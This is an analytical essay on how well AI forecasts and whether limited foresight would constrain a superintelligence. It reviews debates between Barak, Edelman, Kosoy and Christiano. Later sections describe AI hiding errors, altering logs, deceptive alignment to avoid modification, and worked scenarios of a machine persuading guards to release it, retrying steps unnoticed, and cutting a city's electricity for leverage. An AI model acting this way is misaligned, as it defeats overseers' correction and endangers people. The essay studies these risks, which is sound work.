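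Each of 19 language models compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons per model. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects. In the results below, a rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and random guessing would average 0.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
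|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The best model clearly beat the managers. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, since a gap that large could plausibly arise by chance (p = 0.063). Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results also exaggerates its lead. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because most versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71. General ability did not reliably predict a model's score, since the Claude models do well on most common tests but ranked near the bottom of the language models.

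These people were evidently not close to the ceiling on this task, at least when they had only a short summary. That is weak evidence against the strong reading, which requires humans to be near the ceiling for social forecasts. But predicting how much money a project will raise within weeks is very different from predicting how its product will affect society.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting has held so far, though it may not for long. If the best people are already near the limit of how accurate such forecasts can be, AI should match them and then stop improving. But an AI that could improve much further would also have matched them at some point, and that may be what happened in mid-2026. Scores from the next year or two should help show which explanation is right.

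### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

AI systems will readily make longer forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes to estimate a 7 per cent chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Its reasons included the large number of cold viruses, the time that drug trials take and the difficulty of persuading people to use a nasal spray regularly. The reasoning sounds sensible, but nobody can score the forecast until 2040. Even then, one outcome wouldn't show whether 7 per cent was a better estimate than 2 or 15 per cent.

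Tournaments also usually ask forecasters whether something will happen, but a government considering driverless lorries wants to know what will happen if it allows them. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead about causes. For example, towns might be more likely to decline if the government licenses driverless lorries nearby, but only because it tends to license them in regions already losing people. The institute's researchers are studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Unlike with a real country, they can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare what follows.

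Testing models on past events avoids waiting for outcomes, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that several kinds of leakage make it hard to tell whether a model is predicting an event or using later information. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend they didn't know the outcome.

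Search engines can also leak answers by returning articles with the wrong dates. The choice of questions can leak answers too. Suppose a tester takes a list of questions about whether certain events will happen before 2050 and keeps only those that already have answers. Nearly all the answers will be yes, because most of these questions can't be answered no until 2050.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

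A model trained only on texts from before 1900 would avoid most of these leaks. Researchers could ask it for the probabilities of events 5, 20 and 50 years ahead, then compare its Brier scores with those of a simple baseline, such as extending past trends, and of any forecasts people made at the time. A program should generate the questions from statistics, because someone who knows how history turned out might unintentionally choose revealing ones. For example, it could generate a question for each American county in the 1900 census about whether the county would have fewer people by 1930.

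Nobody seems to have run this test in full, but several groups have built suitable models. The largest is probably talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and calculated the probability it assigned to the wording. The probability was lower for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and levelled off for later events.

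This might show that foresight fades further into the future, but it is a poor measure of forecasting. A description can be improbable because it contains a new word, such as "Sputnik", even if the model would have assigned a fair probability to a satellite launch. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model trained on no text from after 1840, found a similar rise in models of older texts whether or not their training texts stopped at 1840. The rise alone therefore doesn't show where a model's knowledge ends.

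Talkie's explicit predictions are less impressive. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. Many people in 1930 would have given similar answers.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on texts from 1700 to 1913. Even by a lenient standard, the versions trained to follow instructions could explain only about a fifth of the earlier events in the researchers' test, so they would probably forecast badly even if the future were highly predictable. The researchers mention forecasting only as a possible use for such models.

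Some later text also leaked into both models' training data. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced their model's information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a publication that began before 1913, because the archive had filed later volumes under the date of the first. Such leaks are rare, but a few sentences about suburbs could spoil a test of whether a model can predict them.

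Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A failed forecast by such a model would prove little. But if it could predict, from what was known in 1900, which counties people would leave because of the motor car, and people at the time could not, the strong reading would be hard to defend. Even thousands of correct answers would be evidence about only one technology in one version of history, though, because every county went through the same two world wars and got the same motor car.

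## Whether limited foresight limits power

A machine that can't foresee what driverless lorries will do to a town might still be able to outwit its residents. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the Harvard computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that limited foresight would nevertheless leave such a machine with much less power than people fear. They accept that AI may overtake people at programming, hacking and parts of science, but they doubt the "loss of control" scenario, in which an AI pursues its own goals and takes power from humanity.

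### An AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman classify goals partly by how soon someone can judge the result. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in their sense, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Choosing a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has tried it. Taking over the world would also be long-term, since it would involve years of planning around many people who might react unpredictably.

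The central claim is that skill at processing information helps less as plans get longer. A good model may predict much better than a simple rule over short periods, but its advantage disappears at the prediction horizon.

Suppose a haulier's lead over its rivals shrinks by a fifth each year, apart from random shocks. A forecaster who knows today's lead exactly can explain 64 per cent of the variation in next year's lead, while one whose figures are half as informative can explain 32 per cent. The better information therefore adds 32 percentage points. It adds about five points to a forecast five years ahead, and less than one point to a forecast ten years ahead.

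Barak and Edelman then imagine two competing firms. A human chief executive runs one with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. They think this is the right comparison because people facing a hostile AI would have AI too. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which a manager can understand and check. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy that resembles a queen sacrifice in chess, justified only by an enormous tree of possible moves and replies, and the board would have to follow it blindly for years.

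Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, where unpredictable events would disrupt so many branches of the tree. They expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. If so, people could get most of AI's power from systems with short-term goals, and use those systems to find security flaws and monitor other AIs.

Chess gives some reason to doubt that human judgement will stay useful. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of humans and computers used to beat computers playing alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the humans would add nothing. Business is far less predictable than chess, so human judgement may stay useful there for longer. But if a rival's AI changes its prices every second, a chief executive can keep up only by approving their own AI's recommendations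 unread, which gives that AI control of the firm.

### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman support their claim with Swedish men's scores on tests for military service, which they take from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017). The cognitive ability test is scored from 1 to 9, with an average of 5.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
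| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. But the chief executives of large firms score less than one standard deviation above average, and lower than doctors.

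This inference is weak, because leaders can have modest average scores even if ability matters a lot. Suppose ten independent traits contribute equally to success, and firms pick the best person in a thousand on the combined total. Those leaders would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only about 1.1 on each trait. In the data, the heads of large firms average 0.85, which isn't far from 1.1. The scores also rise with firm size.

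Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018). On a combined measure of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height, the median head of a large company was in the top 5 per cent of the population. Pay rose steadily with these traits, though the correlations were fairly low. In a 2014 version of the study, Adams and colleagues attributed less than a quarter of chief executives' extra pay to the traits. This is consistent with ability being useful but far from sufficient.

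Edelman later agreed that the evidence about chief executives might be the weakest part of the essay. Even perfect data on Swedish managers would cover only the human range of ability, and a superintelligence would be well outside it.

### Growth and small leads

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected that this use of chaos theory applies only to systems that stay within bounds, such as the weather. Wealth and technology have so far kept growing instead of settling into a fixed pattern. Physics must limit them eventually, but Kosoy thinks humanity is far from those limits, which leaves a long-term planner plenty of room to gain an advantage.

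If one firm grows by 5 per cent a year and another by 7 per cent, after thirty years the first will be 4.3 times its original size and the second 7.6 times. The faster firm only has to keep investing slightly better than its rival, and it can do that without knowing what its customers will want in year thirty.

Barak answered that a forecaster can split the future into a trend, which simple rules predict about as well as complex ones, and a chaotic part, which no one can predict in the long run. Kosoy replied that the world contains processes that run at many speeds, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what it should do today.

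Barak's answer is better as a claim about forecasting than about power. Two firms may forecast the growth of the economy equally well, yet one can still own a larger share of it each year. How fast a superintelligence could get ahead this way would depend on economic obstacles, including rivals with their own AIs.

A further objection to the argument from chaos is that chaos limits people too, yet some of them plan much better than others. Chaos alone therefore does not rule out a superintelligence that plans better than any human. To rule one out, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world, which is hard to believe while science is still finding new ones. Some chaotic systems can also be controlled without a forecast. A double pendulum, which has one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but shaking its pivot up and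 down fast enough can hold it upright.

A small lead in foresight can also be decisive. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a brief break in the storms over the English Channel. German forecasters, who had fewer observations from the Atlantic, expected the bad weather to continue, and Field Marshal Rommel went home for his wife's birthday. The Allies landed in Normandy while he was away. The Allied forecast reached only a day or two ahead, and neither side could have predicted the weather in July.

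Small advantages also add up. Suppose one firm gets 55 per cent of its decisions right and its rival gets 50 per cent. After one decision each, the better firm is barely more likely than its rival to be ahead. After 100 decisions each, it has a 74 per cent chance of having made more correct ones, and after 1,000, about 99 per cent.

This calculation partly supports Barak and Edelman, because the advantage comes from many short-term decisions rather than one long-term plan. People with good short-term AIs could make good short-term decisions too, but this defence works only if they can trust those AIs.

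### Danger without better long-range plans

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, agreed with much of the essay. He also expected AI's greatest advantage to be in short, well-defined tasks, and he doubted stories in which an AI wins through a plan too deep for anyone to follow. But he argued that AIs could become dangerous even if they planned no further ahead than people do.

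His main example is a company that trains an AI to write software. The company could judge the code by reading it along with the AI's explanation, or by running it and looking at users' reactions in the first hour. The second method would probably be a better test, but it would also reward an AI for hiding errors, altering logs or faking users' reports.

Suppose the company discovers the tampering months later and uses those cases to train the AI not to do it. The AI might learn not to tamper, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that people will eventually notice. In the second case, it would be choosing actions based on what people would find out months later, so the company would have accidentally given it a long-term goal.

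Christiano also described what researchers call *deceptive alignment*. Suppose an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. It would then have a reason to do well on every test, because good results discourage its developers from changing it. Its results would look the same as those of an AI that simply wanted to do the task.

Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if AI developers kept using roughly the methods of the time. He gave deceptive alignment a 25 per cent chance of becoming a serious problem that resisted simple fixes. He put the overall risk of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent.

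Edelman replied that an AI that tampers, like a dishonest accountant, harms the firm that uses it, so firms have good reasons to stop it. He contrasted this with a factory's carbon dioxide emissions, which mostly harm others. He also expected that AIs would hide their tampering imperfectly and that people would be alarmed by the cases they found. He considered deceptive alignment plausible but speculative, and argued that it would make the essay's conclusion wrong only if it happened extremely consistently, because otherwise people would still have honest AIs that were just as powerful.

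Barak answered that companies would divide the work. One AI would write code and another would look for bugs, and managers would judge each by something simple, such as how quickly a web page loads. Christiano agreed that this would help, but worried about what happens when the AIs know far more than their managers. He compared this to asking people who know nothing about software to settle arguments between senior engineers who care only about looking good that day.

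The essay also argues that training on short tasks won't usually produce long-term goals. GPT-3, an early language model, learned to predict one word at a time. If it had been maximising its total score over a long text, it could have repeated "blah" until the next "blah" became easy to predict. It didn't, because its training never rewarded predicting one word less well in order to predict later ones better. The argument was reasonable in 2022, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward) had achieved little outside games. AI companies have since used reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks with many steps, so the argument applies to less of how they now build AI.

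Christiano's reply is the strongest objection to the argument that limited foresight makes AI safe. If companies hand most of their work to AIs, and those AIs share a reason to deceive the companies, the AIs could take control even if they could see no further ahead than humans. People would depend on some AIs to restrain the others, and those AIs might join the takeover instead. How likely this is depends mainly on how well people can train and monitor AIs, rather than on how far ahead the AIs can predict.

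### Acting on an incomplete model

A planner can cope with poor foresight by planning a few steps ahead, taking only the first one, looking at the result and planning again. Engineers call this *model predictive control* and use it to run chemical plants.

Suppose unpredictable events push a firm's costs up or down by about £1 million each month. If the firm never reacts, the errors accumulate, and after ten years its costs are typically about £11 million from the target. If it corrects the whole error every month, they are typically about £1 million from the target. The firm doesn't need to predict any of the 120 events, but it must notice each error promptly and be able to undo it. As in the control of chaotic systems, this method can fail if there is a long delay or an error can't be reversed.

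A planner can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Suppose a haulage company must build a depot in the north or the south, and a law that parliament will pass in five years will determine which site earns £100 million and which earns nothing. If both outcomes are equally likely, building now earns £50 million on average. If the company can instead pay £10 million to reserve both sites until the law passes, it is sure to make £90 million. A perfect forecast of the law would add only £10 million to that.

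Money, computing power and allies are useful in almost any future, so a planner that can't tell which future is coming has an extra reason to collect them. Limited foresight might therefore encourage a machine with unintended goals to accumulate power.

The planner's model can leave out anything that doesn't affect its decisions. DeepMind's MuZero, described in 2019, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being told the rules. It turns what it observes into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers would change after each possible move. It uses the numbers to estimate the immediate reward, the best next move and the likely final result. It searches through many imagined sequences of moves, makes one real move, observes what happens and starts again.

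MuZero's developers trained it by correcting errors in those three estimates, and didn't require the numbers to reproduce the picture on the screen. If the colour of the sky in a game never affects the score, the model can leave it out. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, although AlphaZero had been given the rules.

MuZero shows that a program can make excellent decisions with a very incomplete model, but it learned what to leave out by playing millions of games, and events such as the arrival of driverless lorries can't be replayed. A program can also perform excellently on average and still fail in particular situations. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against KataGo, a program far stronger than any professional. He used a tactic that researchers had found by training another program to search for KataGo's weaknesses.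 KataGo had seldom needed a defence against this tactic in games with ordinary opponents.

### What a capable agent has to know

A planner can leave a lot out of its model, but there is a limit to how little it can know. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. The model here is a set of estimates of how likely each action, taken in each state, is to lead to each possible next state.

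The goals in the theorem are sequences of up to n steps, or choices between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine by carrying out a series of operations, or else find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's chance. Anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for each goal can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

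|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof works out probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent must choose between two goals: that a certain action works at most k times in 100 attempts, or that it works more than k times. A good agent picks whichever is more likely. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 30, the action must work about 30 per cent of the time. The agent's choices contain this information even if it never stored the number anywhere.

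If the agent can handle goals of 101 steps with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the formula limits its model's error to about 7.5 percentage points for an event with a 50 per cent chance. An agent that handles longer goals or fails less often must have a more accurate model.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event has a one in 1,000 chance, the same agent's error could be nearly five times the true probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

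Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents because they failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude that if an agent can't feasibly learn to model a domain, nobody can guarantee that it will succeed at long tasks there. The agent would have to learn as it went along, no faster than the world responded to its actions. This conclusion is close to the fourth premise of the bounded-simulation argument, but it comes from a mathematical result instead of historical examples.

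But the theorem assumes that the agent can observe its environment fully, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A society fits none of these assumptions. People's intentions are hidden, new technology changes how they respond, and nobody can make an invention unknown again. Richens and colleagues think the limits are probably even stronger in realistic environments, though they say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about the things it can't observe.

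The theorem also compares the agent with the best possible agent, which may itself fail often. If no agent could achieve some goal more than 30 per cent of the time, one that achieves it 27 per cent of the time has a failure rate of 10 per cent by this measure. The agent has to estimate probabilities well, but it doesn't have to know what will happen. An agent competing with people can win even with a poor model if theirs is worse.

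### Manipulating people

Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence would give an AI great power to manipulate people. They compare the task to an adult trying to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child, which is difficult despite the adult's greater intelligence. One answer is that an adult can get the bone by offering the dog some meat, which wouldn't occur to another dog.

There is also direct evidence that AI can change minds. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported an experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a language model. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model answered each objection as it came up, another case of correcting course after every observation, and did not need to predict the participants' lives. However, it was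 arguing for the truth, and persuading people to act against their own interests may be harder.

Manipulating a crowd can be easier to plan than manipulating a particular person. If each reader independently has a 2 per cent chance of being persuaded by a message, a machine that sends it to a million readers can expect to persuade about 20,000, give or take a few hundred. The machine can't predict which readers those will be, but it may not need to.

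The same applies when a machine needs only one person's help. Suppose that any of 100 guards could let it out of a secure building, and each has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing. If it can ask them all, the chance that at least one agrees is over 99 per cent. If one refusal in ten leads to a report, and the first report ends the attempt, the machine's chance falls to about 34 per cent. Here quick reporting protects the defenders far more than the machine's inability to predict what each guard will do.

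### Seizing power without a rehearsal

AlphaZero could try a move, see where it led and go back to the same position. Barak and Edelman point out that an AI acting in the real world can't do this, and that long tasks give it very little to learn from. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, fewer than one in 100 attempts gets through 100 steps. A machine that learned only from complete attempts to seize power would get almost no useful feedback, and people would presumably stop it after its first attempt.

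A superintelligence could practise many parts of a plan separately. It could attack copies of a computer system before attacking the real one, and learn to persuade people through ordinary conversations. But it could not rehearse how governments, armies and the public would react to the whole plan.

The power of a superintelligence with limited foresight would depend heavily on whether it could recover from mistakes. If a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of working, and any failure ends the plan, it succeeds only 12 per cent of the time. If the machine can retry each failed step once without anyone noticing, the chance rises to 82 per cent with no improvement in foresight.

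People have often seized power without foreseeing what would happen. Napoleon Bonaparte's coup in November 1799 almost collapsed when hostile deputies shouted down his poor speech. His brother rallied the soldiers outside, and they cleared the hall. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Most of these plotters already commanded soldiers, which an AI might not. But their record shows that control of armed force can largely make up for poor prediction.

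Uncertainty might still deter a machine that has a lot to lose. Suppose it would get 60 per cent of what it wants by cooperating with people, everything by taking power, and nothing if it tried and failed. It would gain from trying only if its chance of success were above 60 per cent. If it expected its developers to replace it soon, cooperation might be worth only 5 per cent, and a 6 per cent chance of success would be enough. Limited foresight therefore offers less protection against a machine that has little to gain from cooperating.

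### Advice about new technology

If a government asked a superintelligence whether to license driverless lorries, Barak and Edelman would want it to explain its advice in terms that people can check. They note that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, which is why undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics even though physicists took so long to discover it. Checking works well for the design of a bridge, but the explanation for a forecast about a town in thirty years can be clear, persuasive and wrong, and nobody can test the forecast in time.

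The government could instead ask for predictions about the first two years, such as how many depots will close and what the remaining ones will pay. If these are badly wrong, it has a reason to distrust the longer forecast before the licences come up for renewal. Correct predictions would be weaker evidence about the longer forecast, because a model of freight alone can be exactly right in the first year and useless by the tenth, as the freight and warehousing example showed.

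Counting successes across many towns doesn't fully solve the problem either. If a recession hits all 100 towns at once, their declines are more like one piece of evidence than a hundred.

Poor predictability also makes dishonest advice harder to detect. Suppose honest advice would lead to decline in about 30 of 100 similar towns, and an adviser with some other goal gives advice that leads to decline in about 35. Even if the towns' fortunes were independent, an honest adviser would see 35 or more declines about one time in six through bad luck alone. The government couldn't reasonably accuse an adviser on that evidence. It would need to examine how the AI reached its advice, or compare the advice with that of AIs trained by different developers.

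An adviser can be valuable even if it can't foresee the long-run effects of a decision. It can work out which early signs to watch for, which decisions a government can still reverse, and which plans do acceptably well in most futures. The government has less reason to accept a plan that looks good only if a particular chain of events happens over thirty years. Barak and Edelman's suspicion of elaborate strategies is sound on this point, whether or not it holds as an argument about AI takeover.

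### Harm that the AI did not expect

An AI with good intentions could still cause a disaster it didn't foresee, as Midgley did with CFCs. A superintelligence would probably make fewer such mistakes per invention, but it might produce many more inventions.

Suppose people introduce 30 major technologies in some period, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing severe harm that nobody expected. The chance of at least one such harm is 26 per cent. If a superintelligence halves the risk of each technology but introduces 300 in the same period, the chance rises to 78 per cent. Testing each technology for longer would lower the risk, but it would also reduce the speed that people wanted from the superintelligence.

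An agent can perform well for years with a poor estimate of rare events. The agent in the theorem could treat a one in 1,000 danger as impossible and still achieve its goals nearly as often as the best possible agent. If thousands of firms use copies of that agent, every copy makes the same mistake. A danger that each firm would face once in 1,000 years would then strike several of them every year, and none of their agents would have prepared for it.

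A hostile machine could also misjudge the effects of its actions. It might cut a city's electricity to gain a bargaining advantage, expecting the hospitals' generators to last until it got what it wanted. If the generators failed, patients would die whether or not its bid for power succeeded, even though the machine had no use for their deaths.
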